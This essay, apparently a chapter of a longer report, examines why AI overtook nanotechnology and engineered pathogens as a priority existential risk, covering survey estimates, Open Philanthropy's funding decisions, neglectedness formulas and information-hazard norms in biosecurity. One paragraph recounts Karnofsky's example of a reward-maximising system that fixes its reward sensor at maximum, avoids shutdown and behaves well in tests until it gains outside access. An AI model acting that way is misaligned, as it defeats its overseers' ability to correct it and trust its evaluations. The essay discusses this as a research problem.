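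### What deep learning can and cannot explain

By 2008, AI had risen from below nanotechnology to rank equally with it as an existential risk. This was four years before the ImageNet result, and Yudkowsky had changed his mind around 2003, so deep learning played no part in that rise.

Some of the later gap in concern between AI and nanotechnology also appeared too early for deep learning's fame to explain it. In the 2011 LessWrong survey, misaligned AI got about four times as many votes as nanotechnology. LessWrong was hardly typical, but at least one part of the community was already more concerned about AI than nanotechnology.

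Between the 2008 survey and Ord's book, the estimated risk from AI doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the estimated risk from nanotechnology fell by a factor of at least 2.5 and perhaps much more. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the stall in molecular manufacturing explains at least as much of the shift as the advance in deep learning.

It helps to split each estimate into two factors:

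P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(someone builds it by 2100) × P(catastrophe if they do)

ImageNet, Atari and AlphaGo were evidence about the first factor for AI, the chance that superintelligence arrives. They showed that machines were learning quickly but revealed very little about whether a superintelligence would be hostile. Such evidence can raise the total risk only so far. If someone in 2008 thought superintelligence was 60 percent likely by 2100, becoming certain of its arrival would raise their risk estimate only from 5 percent to about 8. To reach 10 percent, they would also have to become more worried about what it would do.

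The stall in molecular manufacturing lowered the chance that anyone would build nanofactories, but it did not change the chance of catastrophe if someone did. With invented numbers, a 50 percent chance that someone builds them and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they do give a risk of 5 percent. If the chance of anyone building them drops to 10 percent, the risk drops to 1 percent. The estimate would also drop to 1 percent for someone who still saw a 50 percent chance of nanofactories being built but decided they were fairly safe, with only a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Two people could therefore give the same number in a survey for quite different reasons.

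If a laboratory built a working nanofactory next year, someone who had thought the technology far off should raise their estimate of the risk to 10 percent, while someone who had thought it safe should raise theirs only to 2 percent. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours both reasoned that the technology was far off. The safety case against gray goo covered only accidents, so it doesn't show that the technology as a whole is safe. Nanotechnology lost its place as a leading existential risk mainly because people stopped expecting it soon, and the original worry about its misuse is still mostly unanswered.

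Setting aside a distant danger can be reasonable if there will be time to return to it. The people Beckstead interviewed thought that anyone watching the field closely would be very unlikely to miss the approach of dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. In AI, however, many people were watching computer Go closely, and AlphaGo still surprised most of them. Physical machines are probably less prone to such jumps than software, since someone has to make and test every new part, but that might not hold if AI systems start doing much of the design work.

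Without deep learning, AI would probably still have ranked above nanotechnology, because the philosophical case for worrying about AI had already been made and nanotechnology was making little progress. But AI might not have had the same lead over engineered pathogens. Donors would have had only a weak reason to fund work on a superintelligence that still looked a century away when biologists could already rebuild dangerous viruses.

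### Protein design as a route back

AI has kept advancing since Ord's book. The leading systems in 2026 are language models, which companies also run as agents that write and test software, use other programs and work for hours on a task with little supervision. Molecular manufacturing has not made comparable progress. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that the field is still at an early stage and lacks a unified discipline, and that older, speculative papers often dominate its literature.

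The most likely way for AI to change that is through proteins. In 2003 Drexler listed protein engineering among the fields making progress towards his goal, and Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry. Ten days before their letters appeared, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had reported the first protein designed from scratch with a shape unknown in nature. The protein was small and stable, with 93 amino acids, but it had no useful function.

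Designing a protein is the reverse of predicting its shape. A designer starts with the shape or function they want and looks for a chain of amino acids that will fold into it. AI now helps at each step. One program generates a backbone of the right shape, another proposes chains that should fold that way, and a structure predictor such as AlphaFold checks whether they would. Researchers then make the most promising candidates in the laboratory and test them. Baker's group has used computational design to make rings that fit around axles, as well as new enzymes. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper.

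None of these is an assembler, but Drexler has described how protein-like parts might lead to one. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy, he imagined a kind of 3D printer that assembles itself from biological molecules and works in liquid. Tiny light-controlled motors would move its printing head in steps of about a nanometre. At each chosen spot, the head would remove a protective chemical group, and building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach there. People could then use such printers to make stiffer machines, which could in turn make the dry factories of *Nanosystems*. Open Philanthropy was still looking into the idea a year later, when it discussed a recent workshop on molecular 3D printing with Drexler and Marblestone (Open Philanthropy, *Dr. Adam Marblestone, MIT Synthetic Neurobiology Group and MIT Media Lab*, 2016).

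Better protein design would help most with the first of these machines. Biological molecules are floppy and heat keeps them jiggling, and design programs don't remove this problem for the later machines. Drexler accepted that his printer could place things only to within about a nanometre, and the factories in *Nanosystems* need to be about ten times as precise. Jones thought soft machines were more promising. He saw no clear way to get from them to hard ones, but he couldn't rule it out. Smalley's question about which reactions would work without water is also still open.

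If AI revives molecular manufacturing, the technologies will arrive in roughly the order Bostrom recommended, with powerful AI first. But the AI that speeds up the chemistry may fall well short of superintelligence. It might then help people build the weapons without being able to provide the defence he was counting on.

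## Open Philanthropy's choice between biosecurity and AI

By the end of 2015, Open Philanthropy had looked at molecular manufacturing and set it aside. Its main choice among catastrophic risks was then between AI and biosecurity, which covers natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. It had ranked biosecurity first at the start of that year, but in 2016 it committed more of its senior staff's time to AI than to any other cause, and by 2024 it was giving AI more than five times as much money as biosecurity. Open Philanthropy favours neglected problems and explained most of these decisions publicly as it made them, so its documents show how much neglectedness contributed to the change.

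### The method and its formula

Open Philanthropy compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Effective altruists often score causes numerically on these criteria. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses three scales, and two extra points on any of them mean that work on the problem does ten times as much good. To illustrate neglectedness, it compares the roughly $300 billion spent on global health each year with the less than $100 million spent on tackling factory farming, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected.

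Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem can choose the cheapest and most promising projects, and later arrivals get what is left. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. That gives

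benefit = S × T × log₂(R) + a constant

where *S* is the size of the problem, *R* is current spending, and *T* is tractability, the share of the problem that a doubling of spending would solve. Each doubling then does the same amount of good, whether it takes a field from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The value of one extra dollar is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to

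S × T / R

*S* and *R* often matter more than *T* in practice. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* notes that the 80,000 Hours scales let size vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and tractability by four. It argues that tractability varies by only two or three orders of magnitude among problems that people bother to analyse.

In an example with invented numbers, two risks are equally large, and doubling the spending on either would remove 1 percent of that risk. The world already spends $1 billion on the first and $10 million on the second. A donor with $100,000 can increase spending on the second by 1 percent, which removes about 0.014 percent of the risk. The same gift would increase spending on the first by only 0.01 percent and remove about 0.00014 percent. The donor therefore does about a hundred times as much good by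 giving to the second.

The advantage shrinks as the gift gets larger, because the later dollars go to a field that has already grown. A gift of $10 million would do about 70 times as much good on the second risk as on the first. A donor with enough money should keep funding the second risk until it also receives $1 billion. If the first risk were ten times as large as the second, the donor should stop once the second receives $100 million. Under the formula, spending on each risk should be proportional to its size times its tractability.

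### Biosecurity ahead of AI

In June 2014, when what became Open Philanthropy was still part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Alexander Berger ranked the three risks he would choose if he had to decide that day in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*: biosecurity, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example by reflecting sunlight), and AI. He wasn't confident that AI belonged above some of the risks he had left out.

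Berger ruled out natural disasters mainly because humans have already survived them for so long. If our species had faced a 10 percent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, it would have had only about a 4 percent chance of surviving 300,000 years. He warned that this reasoning is suspect, since nobody would be around to make the calculation if humanity had died out. But evidence about particular hazards supported the same conclusion. NASA had tracked 93 percent of the nearby asteroids large enough to cause a possible global catastrophe, and none of those was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries.

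He thought nuclear weapons could do as much extreme harm as his three leading candidates, but he left them out because philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on reducing the risk. He knew of no other catastrophic risk, apart from climate change, that received more than single-digit millions.

Biosecurity covered both a familiar danger, pandemic influenza, and a more speculative one from future biotechnology. The American government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation active in the field. On AI, he was inclined to defer to most academic researchers, who did not seem to consider powerful autonomous machines a substantial risk. He guessed that AI would get less money than the other two even if it became a priority.

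Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, added a note to Berger's post saying that he found AI considerably more promising. He thought the stakes could justify the work even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference. He wanted to know whether so few people were preparing because others had good reason to be confident or because they had overlooked something useful, and he guessed the latter.

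Later that year, Open Philanthropy's top contenders were still biosecurity and geoengineering. In early 2015, it ranked biosecurity first and described it as the most threatening risk on its list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". It chose biosecurity partly because the field was complex enough to need a full-time specialist and had enough work for one. Preparing for natural pandemics could also show results sooner, and might reduce the risk from engineered pathogens too.

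The simple formula would have favoured AI if applied to total spending. Biosecurity received $5 billion and AI safety at most about $10 million, so if the two problems were equally large and tractable, an extra dollar for AI safety would have done at least 500 times as much good. Open Philanthropy paid more attention to private money. It worried that Elon Musk's new $10 million commitment might have made AI safety crowded, but it still considered biosecurity despite a government budget 500 times as large.

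### Why AI moved up in 2016

Musk's commitment followed a January 2015 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation of AI to wait for the conference, and sent two representatives. An open letter afterwards convinced Open Philanthropy that a wide range of qualified people thought AI posed real risks and that useful research could begin.

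According to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (September 2015), the staff then spent a lot of time on a grant of about $1.2 million to the institute's research programme. In hindsight, they thought they should have spent less time on it and more on finding a biosecurity specialist. They had also noticed that interest in AI risk was growing quickly. They had previously thought the field offered too little work for a full-time employee, but now thought it might need one.

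AI safety became less neglected during 2015, yet its priority rose, which is almost the reverse of what the formula would suggest. A funder needs people who can do the work, and a field with very few of them may have trouble using money well.

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky assigned one person to AI full time and said that he and another senior colleague would also put significant time into it. AI was therefore the first priority for senior staff time in 2016, but he set no target for AI grants. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million for biosecurity.

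Karnofsky focused mainly on what he called transformative AI, which he defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His full argument for the new priority is in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Criminals or governments might misuse it, and systems pursuing badly specified goals might cause a catastrophe by accident. He could think of no other development that was as likely to change the world so much in that time and had such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes.

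Still, his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident did not have "a high overall likelihood", since he expected people to take precautions. He put AI first because a small chance of a vast loss can matter more than a large chance of a limited one.

Karnofsky had long considered the cause important and neglected. His biggest reservation had been tractability, because the technology might be more than a century away and the AI methods of 2016 might be obsolete by then. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year estimate and partly because he had learned of technical problems that people could already study. One of them concerns systems that learn by maximising a reward, as DeepMind's Atari player did with its game score. A much more capable system might find that it could make its reward sensor always report the maximum, and then avoid being switched off. It could still behave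 well in tests, because it might discover this only once it had enough access to the outside world.

Karnofsky (2016) also recalled, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, that he had first assumed AI researchers had strong reasons for not worrying but weren't bothering to explain them. He thought one reason might be that people could build advanced AI as a tool that answers questions, instead of an agent that acts on its own. As he got to know the field better, he stopped believing that the researchers had good reasons they hadn't explained.

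Beard and Torres attribute AI's rise among effective altruists to neglectedness and tractability. For Open Philanthropy, tractability and a new view of expert opinion seem to have mattered more. Neglectedness helped put AI on its list, but AI was more neglected in 2014, when Berger ranked it third.

### Grants since 2015

Open Philanthropy's early AI grants were small. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, it had given about $7.5 million to the cause by October 2016. Most of that was a $5.5 million grant to launch a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a single biosecurity grant worth more than twice the AI total, $16 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health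 Security.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its work with a growing number of donors. The balance between biosecurity and AI had shifted toward AI long before then. The figures from 2024 onwards come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, whose AI totals include technical safety research, security and training people for the field.

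| Period | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About $1.2 million in one grant | – |
| To October 2016, including 2015 | About $7.5 million | At least $10 million hoped for in 2016 |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* repeats an outside estimate that Open Philanthropy gave about $336 million to AI safety from 2017 to 2024, or 12 percent of its total giving. The figure for 2024 alone would be half of that amount, so the estimate probably leaves out some grants or covers fewer years.

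The recent figures also depend on definitions. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reports that technical AI safety alone grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. He also warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. In August the organisation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is nearly as large as its AI total for 2024.

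Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its funding for both biosecurity and AI between 2024 and 2025, so it has not been moving money from pathogens to AI. AI received between five and six times as much as biosecurity in each year.

### How much biodefense money counts?

The argument that biosecurity is crowded relies mostly on government budgets, and much of that money may do little to prevent extinction. A stockpile of anthrax vaccine could save many lives after an attack, but anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so it could not kill everyone. Preparing for ordinary influenza helps more, because some of the same laboratories and hospitals would respond to an engineered virus. But a plan for a virus that kills one patient in a hundred may fail against one that kills most patients.

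If only 1 percent of the $5 billion budget reduced the risk of extinction, the relevant spending would be $50 million, and AI's advantage in neglectedness in 2015 would have been fivefold instead of 500-fold. There is no agreed figure for this share, and it can change the formula's result more than any likely difference in tractability.

Private donors may also be able to improve how governments spend money. Good Ventures helped pay for a panel that assessed American biodefense and recommended changes to policy and law in October 2015. If a $1 million grant led the government to spend 1 percent of a $5 billion budget well instead of badly, it would redirect $50 million a year. A large public budget can therefore be a reason for donors to enter the field, though officials may not take a panel's advice.

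In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that work against biological weapons is neglected, noting that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The figure shows how little governments jointly spend on enforcing the ban, but it leaves out national programmes, where most work against biological weapons takes place. The treaty also has no inspectors. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system in 2001, and a larger budget for the treaty's small staff would not have changed that decision. The budget may be small partly because governments disagree about what the treaty should do. If so, the work is neglected but also hard to advance with money.

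### Neglect as a warning sign

A problem may also receive little money because experts have looked at it and found nothing useful to do, or because it isn't real. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* points out that people usually combine these three factors as if they were unrelated. If neglected problems tend to be harder to solve, the usual calculation overrates them.

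Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a field is empty because nothing in it would work, and a 10 percent chance that everyone has overlooked it. Its expected tractability is then a tenth of what it would be if it had certainly been overlooked. Even after that discount, a problem a hundred times as neglected as another would still be ten times as promising. Its advantage would disappear only if the chance that nothing would work were 99 percent.

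That result is a reason to distrust the formula, which gives absurd answers when spending is close to zero. If the world spends one dollar on a problem, a second dollar doubles the budget and, under the formula, does as much good as doubling the budget of a billion-dollar field. Almost any imaginary danger would then rank above almost every real one. A funder needs separate evidence that a problem exists and that somebody can make progress on it.

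Karnofsky tried to get such evidence by talking to AI researchers, especially likely critics. His team requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time he wrote, about three quarters of them with established academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected. Most researchers had not spent much time on the question, which suggests that the field had overlooked the problem rather than examined and rejected it.

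This was a sensible test, though a few prominent researchers whom the team expected to be very sceptical declined to talk, and researchers have some reason to be polite to a possible funder. The conversations could show only that the experts had no well-known rebuttal, not that the risk was large or that early research would reduce it.

*Against neglectedness* raises a different objection, that some work does little good until all its parts are finished. AI safety may be like this. If researchers learn to prevent half of the ways a superintelligence could go wrong, the other half might still be enough to kill everyone. Biosecurity has more projects that help even when partly finished. Half a stockpile of good respirators would protect about half as many essential workers, who could keep the water and electricity running. If AI safety has to pass a threshold before it helps much, the first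 few million dollars did less good than the formula implied, and later money might do more.

Coefficient Giving's experience supports a milder version of this. In 2019 it granted $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger says a shortage of talent and clear strategy held back the early field. Grants that trained researchers made later grants more useful, so returns may have risen for a while before diminishing.

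### Is AI safety still neglected in 2026?

AI safety is far less neglected than it was when Karnofsky made his case. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s rough estimates for the field's main funders add up to a little over half a billion dollars in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These totals count some money more than once, because one funder may give to another. Still, $1.8 billion a year is at least 180 times the $10 million that Musk promised in 2015 for a programme lasting several years.

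By the formula, an extra dollar now does less than one 180th as much good as it did then, unless the problem has become larger or more tractable. A larger estimate of the risk could make up only part of the difference. Someone who went from a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to complete certainty would multiply *S* by ten, and tractability would still have to be 18 times as high. Tractability has probably increased. Berger writes that by early 2025 more capable AI systems had made experiments on safety easier, and the main shortages were money and talent instead of promising ideas. Nobody has shown an 18-fold improvement. (The drop is probably smaller than the formula suggests, because the formula exaggerates the value of the first dollars in a field that can't yet use them.)

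An extra dollar for AI safety could do much less good than earlier dollars did and still do more than an extra dollar for biosecurity. Suppose that AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pathogens, as Ord estimates, and that the two problems are equally tractable. If AI safety receives $1.8 billion, then under the formula an extra dollar does equal good in either cause when biosecurity receives $600 million. Which cause should get the next dollar then depends on how much government spending is counted.

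| Biosecurity spending that counts | Total | Better use of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's $150 million only | $150 million | Biosecurity, by a factor of 4 |
| The same, plus a tenth of the 2012 federal budget | $650 million | Nearly equal |
| The same, plus the whole 2012 federal budget | $5.15 billion | AI, by a factor of almost 9 |

By this calculation, biosecurity is the better choice if less than about 9 percent of the federal money reduces the chance of extinction. That seems plausible if most biodefense is designed for smaller disasters. But the calculation combines a 2012 budget with 2026 grants and leaves out spending by other countries and other private donors. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and including that would make AI look more crowded.

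The same formula gives a different answer with the estimates of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who thought AI was 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. On their figures, biosecurity should receive only about $47 million, and Coefficient Giving alone already gives more than three times that. An extra dollar would do more good in AI in all three rows of the table.

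*R* counts only work on the problem, so it excludes what companies spend on making AI more capable. Some people call AI safety neglected because that spending far exceeds spending on safety. It may belong in *S*, since a faster race could make a catastrophe more likely, but that claim needs its own argument.

The scarce resource may now be staff time rather than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If *R* measures experienced researchers and grantmakers instead of dollars, AI safety may be much more neglected than its budget suggests. This would favour training and hiring over larger grants to organisations that can't find staff. Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors, and argues that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years because groups need time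 to expand before the new money arrives.

Berger described the usual aim as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money between causes until the last dollar does as much good in each. With larger budgets, he wanted his staff to think less about the last dollar and more about ambitious goals, such as helping to found a new organisation. Comparing marginal returns is little help in judging such a project, because it may accomplish nothing until it has a founder and a few million dollars.

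The two causes also increasingly overlap. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, the announcement of a 2026 funding round, gives progress in AI as a main reason for the work, because AI could make it easier to develop new biological weapons. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the expected AI safety money, includes biosecurity in its programme on AI resilience. Some of the money counted as AI safety may therefore pay for protection against pathogens, and worry about AI has probably increased funding for biosecurity.

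### What funding says about risk

Open Philanthropy did not set its priorities by how probable each risk was. It passed over nuclear weapons in 2014 without concluding that they were safe, and Karnofsky put AI first in 2016 even though he thought a catastrophic AI accident was fairly unlikely.

Coefficient Giving's AI grants are on course to total about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024, but this growth doesn't measure an increase in risk either. Donors want to give faster, the field can absorb more money, and there is a belief that time may be short. Only that belief is about the danger. Berger, who began as a sceptic, says he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been than he was. Their accuracy is evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and he would have had that evidence even if his organisation had never funded AI safety.

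Funding may still influence estimates of risk through the people it supports. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views in an "echo chamber". Since then his former organisation has helped train many of the people a funder would now consult about AI. It decided in 2015 not to make molecular manufacturing a priority, so a young researcher more worried about that technology had no comparable programme to join.

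## Engineered pathogens and the practice of withholding details

People who work on engineered pathogens often keep their worst scenarios private, because describing a virus that could kill everyone in detail might help somebody make it. Bostrom could describe how a superintelligence might kill everyone without helping anybody build a superintelligence. This difference may have helped AI stay ahead of pathogens in the existential risk community, since newcomers could read and criticize the whole case for worrying about AI but only part of the case for pathogens.

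### Rees's book and his bet

A year after Bostrom ranked engineered pathogens fifth, the British astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century*. The book considered biological threats, nanomachines and superintelligent robots, but Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, wrote that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees most. Turney also wrote that engineered viruses were closer to reality than the book's other dangers.

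Rees feared that technology would give ordinary people the destructive power that only leaders of nuclear states had held. He wrote in *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003) that an attack would need only "a fanatic or weirdo with the mindset of those who design computer viruses", not a terrorist network. He gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting the century. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, had more faith in human ingenuity. Rees was discussing the survival of civilisation rather than extinction, which may explain part of the difference between his ranking of the risks and Bostrom's.

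In 2002 Rees also offered a public bet on the Long Bets website. He predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident with the same effect as an attack, would cause a million casualties in a single event within six months, starting no later than the end of 2020. A million people is about one in 8,000 of today's population, so he could expect to win without thinking that a pathogen could end humanity. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400, according to Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020*. (Turney had described the original stake as $1,000 and the test as a million deaths, which is stricter than a million casualties.)

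Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. Pinker replied that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. If one capable person in a million would carry out an attack, a million capable people would include about one attacker, but a thousand would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any. Nobody has measured how many people are capable or what fraction of them would attack. Pinker's reply also doesn't cover accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

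Covid-19 killed more than a million people within six months, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. When it fell due in January 2021, Rees and Pinker agreed that they couldn't dismiss a laboratory leak and put off settling the bet, as they explain in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). In 2022, according to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed that Rees would win if two of 11 named health agencies judged a leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. They relied on a Metaculus forecasting question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "no", so Pinker won. He had already conceded in *Betting men* (2024) that winning would not resolve the scientific question. A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin with low confidence but still considered both origins plausible, according to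 Fortune (2025).

The result is therefore poor evidence about how dangerous biotechnology is. Rees himself was no less worried in his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), where he wrote that engineered pandemics were becoming more likely and potentially more severe. By then he had co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, so he was no longer an outsider to the field.

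### The mousepox and bird flu papers

While Rees was warning the public, biologists were arguing about which results to publish. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reviews the two best-known disputes.

The mousepox experiment that Bostrom cited in 2002 had raised fears about smallpox, a related virus. The Australian government thought publishing the results was safer, because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Opponents thought the paper could only help someone who wanted to make smallpox worse. Some experts said the paper had helped by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs.

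Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. If the result was predictable, a skilled attacker learned less from the paper than its opponents feared. But a demonstration removes doubt, and an attacker with limited time would rather copy something that works than test a prediction.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, submitted papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. An American government advisory board recommended against publishing them in full. Researchers paused such work while governments and the World Health Organization debated what to do, and both papers appeared in 2012. The American government stopped funding similar experiments in 2014 and relaxed that ban in 2017.

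Supporters of publication wanted people who monitor wild viruses to know which changes to look for. By 2018 the World Health Organization had counted 860 confirmed human cases of H5N1 since 2003, of which 454 (about 53 percent) were fatal. The true death rate may be lower because mild cases often go unconfirmed. Opponents replied that the researchers were creating a danger instead of studying one, and that the published data would make an attacker's task much easier.

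Lewis and colleagues point out that publishing the papers helps against natural bird flu, while withholding them helps against a human attacker. Choosing between them therefore requires estimating which danger is greater. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments largely unresolved. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta before the board's review, so it was too late to hide that the experiment had worked.

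### Information hazards

In the year of the bird flu dispute, Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave this kind of danger a name and a definition. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of the types he described matter most for pathogens:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
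- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for someone able to work out the details.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out that an idea is promising, even if anyone could already find it in a library.

Attention hazards are the hardest to avoid, because warnings can create them. An attacker has many possible weapons, and a list of society's worst weaknesses shortens the search. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. When Western governments renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that they considered such weapons useful. It began its own programme and used the weapons in the Second World War. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme, although the group never carried out a mass biological attack.

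Publishing a scenario also helps defenders, so silence isn't obviously safer. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone will attempt a particular attack and a 50 percent chance that the attempt would succeed, which makes the risk 0.5 percent. If publication improves defences enough to lower the chance of success to 40 percent but raises the chance of an attempt to 1.5 percent, the risk rises to 0.6 percent. If the author instead tells only the people who can improve the defences, and they improve them just as much, the risk falls to 0.4 percent.

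That last case supports using private channels. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish write that for some ideas, telling one key researcher brings almost all the benefit of sharing and avoids most of the risk. This works only if the author can identify that researcher. Defending against a pandemic may require vaccine makers, hospitals and several governments, and information shared with all of them may leak.

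Private channels also work only if everyone cooperates. Suppose 20 researchers independently think of the same dangerous idea, and each has a 95 percent chance of correctly deciding to keep quiet. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and nobody can take the information back. Researchers can reduce this danger by agreeing to consult one another before publishing. But if any one of them can veto publication, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, they would block about 64 percent of harmless papers.

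The value of withholding details also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, researchers can share easily discovered ideas widely, because those groups probably know them or will find them anyway. If there are many unskilled attackers, they may miss even an easy idea unless someone publishes it. Withholding details is therefore most useful against the lone attacker Rees feared. It is much less useful against a determined state, which has its own scientists and is better placed to attack with the many different pathogens that would make extinction more plausible.

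AI research also carries information hazards. A paper that makes systems more capable can bring a dangerous one closer, and warnings about superintelligence may attract people who want to build it. But the basic case for worrying about misaligned AI can be made without technical instructions. Yudkowsky's claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more matter and energy gives a programmer very little help in building a dangerous system. The equivalent claim about pathogens, that some disease could kill nearly everyone, is also safe to publish, but a sceptic will ask which disease, and a detailed answer could help someone create it.

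### Did silence keep pathogens in second place?

In the proposed explanation, withholding details lowered pathogens in the ranking by limiting what outsiders could read. People who worried about AI published long arguments, which attracted recruits and critics, and the critics' objections prompted further work. Biosecurity specialists discussed their most serious scenarios privately, so outsiders saw a smaller and less developed case for worrying about pathogens. Those outsiders then either estimated the risk from pathogens as lower or went to work on AI, where there was more to read.

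The strongest version of this explanation doesn't fit the dates well. Bostrom's 2002 paper discussed mousepox openly and already ranked AI above engineered pathogens. AI also ranked higher at the Oxford conference in 2008, three years before Bostrom published his typology of information hazards. Silence about pathogens may have helped keep AI ahead, but it is unlikely to have put AI ahead in the first place. If this explanation were right, we would also expect the gap to have widened by 2020, but it hardly changed.

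The 2022 forecasting tournament fits the explanation better. The organisers kept extinction by pathogens out of the team discussions, and biosecurity experts and superforecasters disagreed about it far more than experts and superforecasters did about AI. One would expect this pattern if the biosecurity experts had good reasons that they kept private. But very few of them answered, and an open debate about pathogens might not have closed the gap, since the one about AI changed few minds.

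Community surveys don't clearly support the idea that withholding details reduced concern about engineered pathogens. The LessWrong readers who in 2011 thought an engineered pandemic was more likely than misaligned AI to kill most of humanity evidently didn't need a detailed scenario to take pandemics seriously. But such surveys record what people fear, and seldom test whether reading unpublished details would have changed those fears.

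Career advice and forum posts are better evidence that the norm existed. 80,000 Hours tells people who want to work in biosecurity to be careful with sensitive information, and Crawford and colleagues wrote their post to help others judge what to share. The EA Forum's topic entry *Information hazard* still leaves open how far people should suppress dangerous knowledge, since the answer depends on moral views and on what suppression would achieve. None of this shows how many people chose AI because biosecurity seemed to have little substance. The only evidence on that question is testimony from people in the field, and there is no count of the researchers biosecurity lost.

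It is even harder to check whether the private work was better than the public work. A specialist may know of a convincing scenario and rightly refuse to describe it, but someone without one could also claim to be withholding one. Outsiders have to judge the specialist's honesty and competence instead of the argument.

In nanotechnology, by comparison, Drexler and Freitas published their scenarios in detail, which drew famous critics. The fear still faded as people stopped expecting assemblers soon. Public debate probably helped raise concern about AI mainly because AI was advancing at the same time.

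### What secrecy costs

The clearest example of secrecy going wrong concerns botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce. In 2013 researchers reported a new type and said that existing antitoxins could not neutralise it. Because no treatment was known, they got permission to publish without the genetic sequence. That kept the data from attackers but also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment or checking the claim. When other scientists finally obtained samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had helped the false alarm last for years, although the researchers had acted responsibly given what they believed.

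Estimates of extinction risk can have the same problem. GiveWell was not aware of any systematic estimates of the size of biosecurity risks, and critics of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate say he gives too little support for it. Ord might reasonably answer that he shouldn't publish his best examples. But outsiders can't find mistakes in support that is kept private, and people who rely on the same unchecked number may treat it as several independent judgements.

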